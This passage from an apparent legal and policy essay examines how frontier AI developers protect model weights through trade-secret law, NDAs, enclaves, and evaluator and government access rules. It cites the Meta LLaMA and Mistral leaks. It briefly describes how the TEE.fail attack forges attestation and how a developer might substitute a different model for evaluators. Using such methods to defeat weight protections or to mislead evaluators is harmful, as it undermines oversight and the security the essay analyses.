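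The standard for reasonable measures may rise. Sachdev stresses that measures reasonable at one time may not be at another. Gershenson and Pope observe that precautions fit for stagecoach robbers would not work against digital piracy. They think courts may come to expect companies with public-facing AI models to test them against attempts to extract secrets, keep logs and issue narrower credentials. They also worry about an arms race in which companies overspend on protection at the expense of new products. Their main example, OpenEvidence's system prompt, was far more exposed than a weights file. But if most frontier developers come to run insider-threat programs, a jury will find it harder to excuse one that does not. The pledges may then have helped to create a standard, although the evidence of that standard would be the programs themselves.

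Losing trade-secret protection would be an odd penalty for weak security. It can apply only after someone has taken the weights and the developer has sued, and it mainly benefits the defendant.

### Rivals and governments as thieves

Trade-secret law protects a company's commercial interest, while governments sought the pledges partly to protect the public. The difference matters most when the likely thief is a state. In the invented example, suppose the thief is a foreign intelligence service that would use the model for its own hacking and never sell access to it. The developer might then lose only $100 million in business. Cutting the yearly chance of theft from 2 percent to 1 percent would save the developer $1 million a year on average, so the same control would no longer be worth its $3 million cost. Posner's balance does not include the damage the hacking might do to other people,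 which could run to billions of dollars.

*Du Pont* also favors the developer. A company whose published framework discusses state hackers could hardly call an attack by them unanticipated, but it could call the attack unpreventable, citing RAND's judgment that robust defense against the most capable states is not currently possible. A jury might therefore find security measures reasonable if they could stop a departing engineer or a criminal gang, even if they would fail against an intelligence agency. Winning a trade-secret case is thus poor evidence that a developer's weights are safe from a government.

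### A published security claim as evidence

A developer's own framework is likely to matter more in court than a pledge it signed with others, because the framework describes the protection that company thought its weights needed. Having followed the framework helps the company's case. IPWatchdog's list of measures that courts have accepted begins with having a written plan for protecting trade secrets and following it. In *Houser v. Feldman*, another case in Sachdev's survey, a court let a claim proceed partly because the owner alleged that it had followed protocols recommended by the National Institutes of Health. Records of a well-run system would also support the inference of theft that Posner described. If a rival had weights that had existed only on a few monitored servers, a jury could easily infer that they were stolen.

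A published security framework helps the defendant if the company ignored it. If a developer had announced that only 30 employees can copy its weights, and the defendant's lawyers found 400 accounts with permission to do so, they would not need an expert to establish what the developer should have done, because it had already told the public. IPWatchdog warns that sloppy implementation of sensible measures can destroy secrecy.

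Breaking one of its own security rules does not necessarily defeat a company's trade secret claim, though. Rockwell's agreements required machine shops to return its drawings, but Rockwell did not enforce that requirement, and its claim survived. It had a business reason for leaving the drawings with the shops, which would need them again if Rockwell reordered the part. A developer that records why it allowed an exception will be much better placed to show that its measures were reasonable than one whose staff forgot the rule.

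A developer may still have to disclose the redacted parts of its framework in a lawsuit. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which regulates frontier AI, requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. The act gives trade-secret defendants no special right to see this information, but they could ask a court to order the developer to produce it under seal.

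All this gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, which are harder to break, but vague promises are also poor evidence of care. A developer that publishes specific controls and follows them has better evidence for its own lawsuits. It may also make its competitors' lawsuits harder to win, because a defendant could ask why the competitor suing it had not done the same.

### Enforcing a broken promise

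The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a theft. A company can deceive customers even about a precaution that no law required it to take. The FTC generally asks whether a statement would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a company advertised an insider-threat program it did not have, an investigator could check the claim and find it false. It would be much harder to show that a company deceived customers by calling its environment "appropriately secure."

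The FTC might also struggle to show that the promise mattered to customers. Someone choosing a chatbot probably cares more about the privacy of her conversations than about the security of the weights. The FTC would have an easier argument if the customer were a hospital that had paid to fine-tune a model on its own records, since someone who stole the weights might extract some of those records.

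In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. The request for documents on safeguards could cover promises about weights, but a subpoena gathers evidence and does not mean that the agency has found a violation.

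California's attorney general can act more directly, because the state's act requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework. The attorney general does not have to prove that anyone relied on the framework or stole anything. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a competitor or customer who discovers a violation can do no more than report it.

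The act treats breaking a framework's rules differently from making a false statement. If a framework requires a review of access to the weights every six months and nobody carries one out, the developer has breached the act, even if its managers believed the reviews were happening. But if a spokesperson told the public that the reviews were happening, the developer has a defense to a charge of making a false statement, provided the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The act also bars smaller frontier developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to large developers.

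A $1 million penalty is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and it is less than the $3 million yearly cost of the control in the invented example. The total could be higher if a court counted each missed review or unprotected server as a separate violation, which the act leaves open. A developer can also lower its own standard by publishing the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can then hold it only to the weaker version.

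The publicity and the findings might harm the developer more than the fine. If the attorney general proved that a developer had ignored its own rules on access to weights, later defendants in trade-secret suits would cite the case. The developer would also have to be careful about what it told different audiences. If it gave a glowing account of its security in a trade-secret complaint, state officials could compare that account with its framework.

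New York is preparing to enforce similar duties under its RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring report that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit on November 17, 2026 to lead enforcement of the act and provide technical expertise to her office's investigations. Her investigators will need that expertise to check whether a developer's encryption matches the description in its framework.

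## Sharing weights with cloud hosts, customers and evaluators

Some copies of a developer's weights have to leave its own offices and servers. Cloud companies run frontier models on developers' behalf, some customers want a model on machines they own, and outside evaluators sometimes need to examine a model's internals. The law lets a developer share a trade secret in these ways as long as every recipient has a duty to keep it confidential. Most of those duties come from contracts, whose requirements vary widely. Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024 shared weights with selected outsiders and later found them on public websites.

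### Why a duty of confidence matters

The U.S. Supreme Court stated the basic American rule in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a dispute over test data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given to a federal agency. The Court wrote that if an owner discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation to keep it confidential, "his property right is extinguished". Monsanto could still have used the data after disclosure, for example to develop new products, but the Court thought this irrelevant because the property right is a right to keep the data from competitors.

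Taken literally, this means that a developer could lose its trade secret by giving the weights to a single researcher who had not promised confidentiality, even if she never showed them to anyone. Such a promise would have preserved the secret.

The duty of secrecy also affects whether the developer can sue third parties who get the weights from the first recipient. If that recipient owed no duty, they breached nothing by passing the weights on, and the third party has probably done nothing wrong either.

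A court can sometimes find a duty of confidentiality without a signed agreement. In the Neuron Space case, the startup had labeled the material it showed investors "Confidential & Proprietary". Faegre Drinker reports that the judge relied on a Ninth Circuit precedent under which "implicit business expectations" of confidentiality can be enough to get a claim to trial. Developers sharing weights would be poorly protected by such expectations alone, because they would have to convince a court that the industry shares them.

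### What the agreement has to cover

Suppose a developer lends its weights to a testing company for three months. A suitable NDA would contain at least these clauses:

| Clause | What it should do | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | Allow only the agreed tests | The tester trains its own product on the model and argues that nothing forbade it |
| Named personnel | List the people who may use the copy | After a leak, nobody knows whom to question |
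| Onward transfer | Forbid passing the file to contractors or affiliates without written consent | A contractor receives the weights without promising the developer anything |
| Security standard | Specify controls, such as encryption and machines with no internet connection | A thief takes the weights from an ordinary office server, and the tester has broken no specific promise |
| Audit | Let the developer inspect machines and access logs | The developer learns of bad security only when the weights appear online |
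| Breach notice | Require a warning within hours of a suspected theft | The developer loses the short period in which it might contain the copies |
| Return or deletion | Cover backups and fine-tuned versions, and require written confirmation | Forgotten copies outlast the project |
| Duration | Keep the duty in force for as long as the weights are secret | The tester becomes free to use or publish them on a fixed date |
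| Disclosure required by law | Let the tester obey a court order after warning the developer, where the law permits a warning | The tester must choose between the contract and the court, and the developer gets no chance to ask for a seal |

An agreement may also restrict what an evaluator can say about its findings, but protecting the file does not require that.

Some of these clauses help the developer even if nobody breaks them. Chambers lists need-to-know restrictions and return-of-materials obligations among the steps courts have credited when deciding whether an owner took reasonable measures. The clauses are much less useful for recovering money. A testing company with a few million dollars could not pay for weights that cost hundreds of millions to produce, whatever damages the contract specified. A developer should therefore care most about the clauses that make a leak less likely.

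A company that receives a trade secret can be liable for passing it on without permission, even to a company bound by an NDA. Blue Cubed, the defendant in the Neuron Space case, admitted passing one of Neuron's technical documents to another company without permission, but argued that this was harmless because the other company was under an NDA. According to Faegre Drinker, the court held that the disclosure was still misappropriation, and that the second NDA might only reduce the damages. By that reasoning, a cloud host that copied a developer's weights to a subcontractor's servers without consent could be liable even if the subcontractor kept them secure. Chambers advises companies to use contracts that bind every party in the chain and continue to bind them after they get access.

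### When the duty expires

Lawyers often put an end date in an NDA out of habit, which can be expensive. In August 2011 BladeRoom, which designs modular data centers, drafted an NDA for a possible sale of the company to its competitor Emerson Electric. One paragraph said that the parties' obligations "shall be continuing", but that the agreement would end two years after its date. The sale fell through, and Emerson later won a contract that BladeRoom had also wanted, for a Facebook data center in Sweden. A jury found that Emerson had breached the NDA and stolen BladeRoom's secrets. The jury awarded $30 million, and the judge added $30 million in punitive damages and roughly $18 million in fees.

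The Ninth Circuit overturned all of it in *BladeRoom Group Ltd. v. Emerson Electric* (2021). The court applied English law, which the parties had chosen, and held that every duty of confidence under the NDA had ended in August 2013, three months before Facebook formally selected Emerson's proposal. The trial judge had thought it absurd that a contract for protecting information would release it after two years, but the appeals court considered the wording unambiguous and ordered a new trial.

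Analog Technologies developed temperature-control technology with Analog Devices under a 2000 agreement, and a 2015 license barred Analog Devices from sharing some of it. Bloomberg Law's *Analog Devices Again Defeats Trade Secret Theft Accusations* (2024) reports that a federal appeals court rejected Analog Technologies' misappropriation claim because Analog Devices no longer had to keep the information secret.

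Other courts are more lenient. Holland & Knight (2018), a law firm, describes two decisions by federal courts in California that treated an expired NDA as only one fact for the jury to consider when deciding whether the owner had protected its secret. But it also describes courts that reasoned that a written NDA replaces any implied duty of confidence. In those courts, an owner whose NDA has expired may be worse off than one who never had an NDA and relied on an implied duty.

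A confidentiality duty that lasts until the weights become public through no fault of the recipient is safer than one that expires after two years. Model weights lose commercial value quickly, but a two-year-old model may still be on sale or still be dangerous.

### Who holds a copy

Cloud hosts have custody of a model's weights because the model can't run on their machines without them. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Microsoft was the only outside company to which it distributed proprietary weights. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models, including the weights, would last through 2032. In that announcement, they did not explain what security standard Microsoft had accepted or whether OpenAI could inspect Microsoft's servers. Amazon and Google, which Fortune (2025) describes as Anthropic's backers, also sell access to Claude through their clouds.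 Their terms for protecting its weights do not appear to be public.

Google also competes with Anthropic, so a purpose limit is especially important in a contract for Google to host Claude. The people who run Claude on Google's machines work for the same company as the people who train Gemini. A technical barrier between the two groups would help, but Anthropic would need audit rights to know whether it worked.

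Some customers, such as banks and government agencies, will not send their data to anyone else's servers. In 2025 Google began offering Gemini on machines in customers' own data centers, with encrypted hardware to protect the weights from the customers. A developer could also send the weights to a customer and trust the customer to keep them secret, as Mistral did.

Licensees that build a model into their own products may need to change the weights as well as run them. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and its own private cloud. Apple therefore probably holds some version of the weights, but the companies did not publish the terms. The contract for such a deal has to specify who owns the altered version and what happens to it when the license ends, because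 a licensee required to delete only the original file would still have a working model.

Outside evaluators usually get only query access, and Bucknall and colleagues found that they commonly test models through the developer's API. Some get higher usage limits, subsidized credits or permission to fine-tune the model, but this is still close to what ordinary customers get, and developers do not disclose the exact terms. Because developers grant access voluntarily, evaluators have little power to bargain for more. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement could instead force developers to give access that compromises their security.

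Query access can also spread beyond the people a developer chose. Fortune (2026) reported in April that an unauthorized group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

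The report did not concern stolen weights, so Anthropic could still shut the group out by closing accounts and replacing the vendor's credentials. Lindner's point about numbers also applies to custody, and is a good reason for an NDA to name the individuals who may handle a copy, not just their employer.

### Evaluation is not deployment in California

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The law defines deployment as letting a third party use, modify or copy a model, or combine it with other software. Giving someone the weights would plainly count, and so would selling query access.

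The act lets a developer share a model with a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it without first publishing a report on the model. Without this exception, a large developer would have to describe outside testing done before launch before that testing began, because its report must summarize its risk assessments and how far third-party evaluators were involved. The exception applies whether the third party holds the weights or only queries the model, and it probably also covers a cloud company that holds unfinished weights during training.

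Early-access customers are harder to classify. A bank that uses a new model in its daily work and sends the developer a list of faults is helping to evaluate it, but evaluation is hardly the primary purpose. A developer that called all its early customers "testers" to postpone its report would stretch the definition.

The exception does not relax a large developer's duty to describe how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders, including evaluators. Weights shared with a single testing company would still seem to be unreleased.

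### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, LLaMA outperformed OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests. Meta offered the weights to researchers at universities, government agencies and nonprofits who applied and accepted a noncommercial license. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Anyone could then download it through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

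Meta asked websites to remove the copies, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, complied. On March 20 Meta asked GitHub, a site for sharing code, to remove a user's repository containing a program that downloaded LLaMA from an unofficial source. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), Meta asserted copyright and "exclusive rights" in the model but did not mention trade secrets. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, most of them copies of the user's.

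Meta had good reason not to rely on trade-secret law. Its *LLaMA License Agreement* limited licensees to noncommercial research and prohibited military and surveillance uses, but it had no confidentiality clause, set no security standard, and gave Meta no right to audit licensees or be notified of a breach. Meta could end the license at any time, but the agreement did not require former licensees to delete the weights.

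The license even allowed researchers to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" of the software for noncommercial research, and explained what notices to include with each copy. Under the rule in *Monsanto*, Meta therefore probably lost any trade secret when it sent the weights to the first licensee, several days before the leak. Meta could have argued that approving researchers one by one implied a duty of confidence, but a court would have found that difficult to accept because Meta's own license permitted distribution.

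Whoever posted the link had probably still broken the license, since releasing a model to the public is not noncommercial research. But Meta would have had to find that person to sue for the breach. People who downloaded the weights from BitTorrent had never accepted the license, so Meta could pursue them only through copyright, which may not protect weights at all. Meta eventually stopped sending notices.

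In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, through the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what safeguards it had used to stop them from passing the model on. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API or a restricted environment on its own servers, either of which would have kept the weights at Meta.

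Meta then published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, under a license that allowed commercial use with two unusual limits. Fortune (2023) reported that companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate license, and that nobody could use the model to improve a competing language model. These terms protected Meta from its largest rivals but did not require secrecy.

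### Mistral's early-access model, 2024

In late January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar language model on Hugging Face, and a link to it soon appeared on 4chan. The Decoder reported that the model equaled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most early tests by users, and came second only to GPT-4 in one. People began to suspect that Mistral had made it.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had trained from Llama 2 so that it could start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was quantized, meaning that its weights were stored with fewer digits so that the model could run on cheaper computers. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show which customer received a copy. Mensch did not explain whether Mistral had traced the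 leak through the watermark.

VentureBeat found that Mensch had left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", instead of demanding that the site remove the files. The files were still there when VentureBeat published its article.

Mistral may have had a much better legal claim than Meta. If its customer had agreed to keep the model confidential, the employee's upload was a breach, and the European directive would have let Mistral act against anyone who knowingly used the uploaded model. Mistral has not published the agreement, so we don't know whether it required confidentiality. Mensch also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which a defendant could have quoted as evidence that the company had not taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

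Mistral in effect gave up any trade secret in the leaked version by leaving the files online. The original full-precision weights were technically still secret. Other users converted the leaked file back to the original format, but this could not restore the precision that quantization had removed. Keeping the original weights secret had little commercial value, because the public could already use a model that performed nearly as well.

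Mensch's relaxed reply made business sense because the model was old, Mistral was known for releasing weights, and the leak was good publicity for the better models it was preparing. A developer whose stolen model could find serious software flaws could not respond that way. Such a developer can learn from the Mistral leak that a watermark may identify a careless customer but cannot recover the file.

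### Encrypted hardware

One way to depend less on a recipient's promises is to give it a machine that can run the model without revealing the weights. Engineers call this confidential computing, and the protected area inside the machine is an enclave. Suppose a hospital wants to run a closed model in its own building:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the hospital, which cannot read them.
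2. The hospital's machine starts a program that the developer has approved, in memory that the rest of the machine cannot read.
3. The processor computes a hash of that program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This step is called attestation.
4. The developer checks the signature and the hash. If both are correct, it sends the decryption key directly to the enclave.
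5. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model. Hospital staff can send queries and read the answers, or switch the machine off, but they cannot copy the weights.

The hospital gets much of the privacy of having custody, while the developer keeps much of the control it would have if it offered only query access. For instance, the developer can refuse to send the key again after a contract ends, which is more reliable than asking the customer to confirm in writing that it has deleted the file.

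However, the developer has to trust the chip manufacturer and make sure its own approved program has no flaw that leaks the weights. An enclave also doesn't prevent distillation, because the model's answers still leave the machine. The most serious weakness is vulnerability to physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a homemade device between a server's processor and its memory to extract the secret keys used for attestation. An attacker with those keys can make an ordinary machine pass for a protected one, and the developer will then send it the decryption key. Chip manufacturers generally do not promise to stop attacks of this kind.

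Someone breaking in over the internet could not fit such a device, but a customer with the machine on its own premises could. Enclaves are therefore least reliable on customers' premises, where developers need them most. They still make theft harder and more obviously deliberate, which would help the developer in court. A developer would be wise to combine them with an NDA that forbids tampering and allows inspections.

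### Hiding the model from the tester and the test from the developer

Evaluators also have reasons to keep their tests secret. If a developer sees the questions, it can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then means much less. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks may contain dangerous information.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem when both pairs overlap:

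P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Evaluators can test a model's behavior without its weights, but access to its internal workings allows stronger methods, such as an automated search for inputs that defeat its safeguards. Evaluators also benefit from a version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do at its worst, but developers will be especially reluctant to share it. The developer, in turn, wants proof that the evaluator is following the agreed rules and protecting what it has received. The easiest way to get that proof is to watch everything the evaluator does, including the test, which the evaluator may want to keep private.

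Even modest access can leak information. Evaluators would like to see the probability that a model assigns to each possible next token, because they could then get a precise result without asking the same question many times. But those probabilities can reveal details of the architecture, including the width of the model's internal layers. Bucknall and colleagues think a contract could deal with this risk. That seems reasonable, since the evaluator would have to send many systematic queries and the developer could look for them in its logs.

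Testing through the developer's API protects the weights well but exposes the test questions to the developer. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store their queries, but it is unclear whether evaluators get this or how they could check it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, kept one set of questions off all commercial APIs. When they tested OpenAI's o3 model, they used a "semi-private" set and accepted that it might leak.

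An AI developer could give evaluators a different version of a model from the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues compare this danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software detected official tests and made the cars pollute less while they lasted. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout. A permanent identification number for each version would make substitution harder without revealing anything about the model, and cryptography might eventually prove that the version on sale is the one that passed the test.

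Most technical proposals protect only the developer. In one, evaluators write testing code, which the developer reads and approves before running it on the model. Others use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement about data without revealing the data. A developer could use one to prove that its secret weights produced a certain score, but the existing proposals assume that the developer can see the whole test. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on proving that an API's operator had not recorded an evaluator's queries.

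An enclave can protect both parties, because neither has to see what the other puts into it. Trask and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with an evaluation that hid the model's weights from the evaluator. The evaluator could still see the model's architecture, so a frontier developer using this method would have to reveal that secret to protect its weights. The evaluation could also only run a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with scored answers. The method doesn't yet allow open-ended probing, which is the main reason evaluators want deeper access.

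The two sides could instead give everything to a neutral third party, which would run the test and report the result. This needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control over the process. The third party would also need custody of the weights or access to a machine that held them, so its NDA would need every clause the evaluator's would have needed.

Some people doubt that evaluators should hide their tests from developers at all. After the evaluator now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that knowing more about the methods could have let it help find more concerning behavior. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but say that developers can share that knowledge without seeing the tests. An evaluator could also work openly with the developer while exploring what a model can do, and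 hide a smaller set of questions for the final check before release.

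## Giving governments and courts access to models and weights

Private evaluators depend on whatever access a developer offers them. The American and British governments' testing institutes are mostly in the same position, but the European Commission can demand access to a model on the EU market, including its weights, and fine a company that refuses. Courts can also order a party to a lawsuit to let its opponents inspect a model. A developer can normally give such access without losing its trade secret, because officials, appointed experts and opposing lawyers have duties of confidentiality. But those duties have gaps, and they do little to stop a thief from breaking into the recipient's computers.

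| Route | Can the developer refuse? | What it may cover | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the US and UK testing institutes | Yes | Whatever the parties agree | Usually before release |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Yes | "Access" to a model with advanced hacking abilities | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Article 92 of the EU's AI Act | Only by risking a fine | The model, including weights, source code and hosting systems | Once the model is on the EU market |
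| Court order in a lawsuit | Only by risking sanctions | Material relevant to the case | During the case |

### The American order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order mainly about cybersecurity. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

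The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer can work with the government to choose these partners, who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure. Their access may begin well before the public release. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days of government access.

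The order makes this access subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Limits on use may matter a great deal to a developer dealing with an intelligence agency, because without them the agency could keep the model secret and still use it for its own hacking.

The order refers only to "access" and never mentions weights. It doesn't require developers to give the government a copy of the model, although Wilson Sonsini describes the 30-day window as placing "a pre-release copy of a frontier model" in government hands. A developer could instead give officials accounts on its own servers, with the model's safeguards turned off, and close the accounts on day 30. If it handed over the weights, it would have to trust the government to delete them.

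Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model. The government keeps its powers under other laws, and it used some of them that same month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had revoked access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a "rare Commerce Department directive". OpenAI planned a limited release of its next model after the administration asked for one.

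In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that developers would need government approval for their lists of early partners. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and called participation voluntary. That may be legally correct, but a developer that has just seen the government block a competitor's model may not feel very free to refuse.

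The order does not address how the government might obtain a model from a developer that declines to provide it. Wilson Sonsini points out that the president can still demand information from companies about capabilities that affect national security, as the Biden administration did with AI developers under the Defense Production Act. But that power does not clearly extend to the model itself. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a system of official approval for AI models would need new legislation from Congress.

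### An unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline in early August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Still, an official told Axios that unclassified information was not something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

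Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither phrase clearly. During the review, models would be stored in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. This suggests that developers may hand over copies of the weights, but Axios did not report who would run these environments, so they could be the developers' own.

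Axios also reported that "employees" would have limited access to the models during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company that joins could lose much of the use of its best model for up to a month, which would hurt a company that uses its unreleased models in research. The limit on access would also reduce the number of insiders who could steal the weights just before release.

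According to Nolan, the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order because the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It also finds no public criteria for trusted partners and proposes that NIST publish some.

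The hacking tests need to stay secret for the same reason a private evaluator's questions do, but the reason for keeping the confidentiality terms secret is less clear. A thief would learn nothing useful from a clause requiring officials to delete a model after 30 days, and without seeing the terms, the public cannot know whether the government has promised to delete anything.

### Agreements with testing institutes

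American officials were testing unreleased models well before the order. The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. CAISI later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

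According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

The announcement does not mention weights, and most of this work may not require a copy of them. Classified testing could be an exception, because an agency may not want to send secret questions to a company's computers. A copy of the model would then have to run on government machines, or on machines the developer sets aside for secret work.

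The June order gave the NSA a task that overlapped with CAISI's. That month, Gizmodo reported that CAISI would probably continue evaluating models internally, but that its ability to share findings with the public was in question. The developer's secrets may be safer if officials don't publish any findings, but that would prevent customers and independent researchers from learning anything from the tests.

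Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' consent, as Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first letting the institute test it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, calls this the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Similar American organizations did get access.

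In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more such refusals because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. One refusal does not prove a trend, but it does show that the UK testing institute could not require pre-release tests, however good its testers are.

The American government has so far kept to voluntary arrangements. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House that includes independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the commitment as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

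### The European Commission's power to demand access

By contrast, the EU AI Act's *Article 92* lets the Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate general-purpose AI models and request access to them through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), those means may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the introduction to an online edition, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

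A demand for weights would go roughly as follows:

1. The Commission's AI Office finds a ground for an evaluation. Either the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the act, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. It consults a board of member states' representatives.
2. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. This is the company's best chance to argue that query access would be enough.
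3. The Commission adopts a decision that states the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the possible fines. The decision has to specify the components and technical means of access, and can set minimum speeds for the connection.
4. The company provides the access on time and without restrictions that would materially impede the evaluation.
5. The AI Office or independent experts evaluate the model.
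6. If the Commission finds a violation, it can open proceedings for a fine. It sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply.

A company that refuses access can also be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the EU market.

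The act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission would therefore have trouble using Article 92 to demand access to a model that a company is still developing, which is when the American and British institutes do much of their testing. The United States may get access earlier than the EU, but it needs the developer's agreement, while the EU can compel access.

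It is unclear whether Article 92 covers a model released only to selected partners. The Next Web cited a Bloomberg report that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not have access to Mythos 5.1. Article 92 empowers the Commission, not ENISA, and the Commission might first have to show that Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market.

### Independent experts and logs

The Commission can appoint outside experts, either from its scientific panel or after a public call. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one within at least the previous 12 months, but none of these ties automatically disqualifies them. A strict ban would exclude many of the best candidates, since developers already hire the leading evaluators to test their models.

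Before appointing an expert, the Commission must also assess the expert's information security, and the expert must promise to keep business secrets confidential. The company can object to the choice of expert, giving reasons, but cannot veto it. Like the White House commitments of 2023, the regulation has the weakness of not specifying which attackers the security should withstand. It requires only "appropriate security protocols", which a small university laboratory might have while still being far easier to break into than the developer.

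Under the European regulation, the Commission can order a company to disable any logging that would record how officials use the model, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Keeping the tests secret from the company is a reasonable purpose, but the provision works against the company's own security, because the company uses logs to notice when someone is copying its weights. The American framework, by contrast, reportedly requires detailed logs during a review.

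The company could meet most of both sides' needs by recording who connected and how much data left its servers, but not the questions or answers. The words "to the extent necessary" can be read to allow this. A developer would be wise to propose it during the structured dialogue, since an order that prevented anyone from monitoring for theft would be hard to defend as necessary.

### Confidentiality under Article 78

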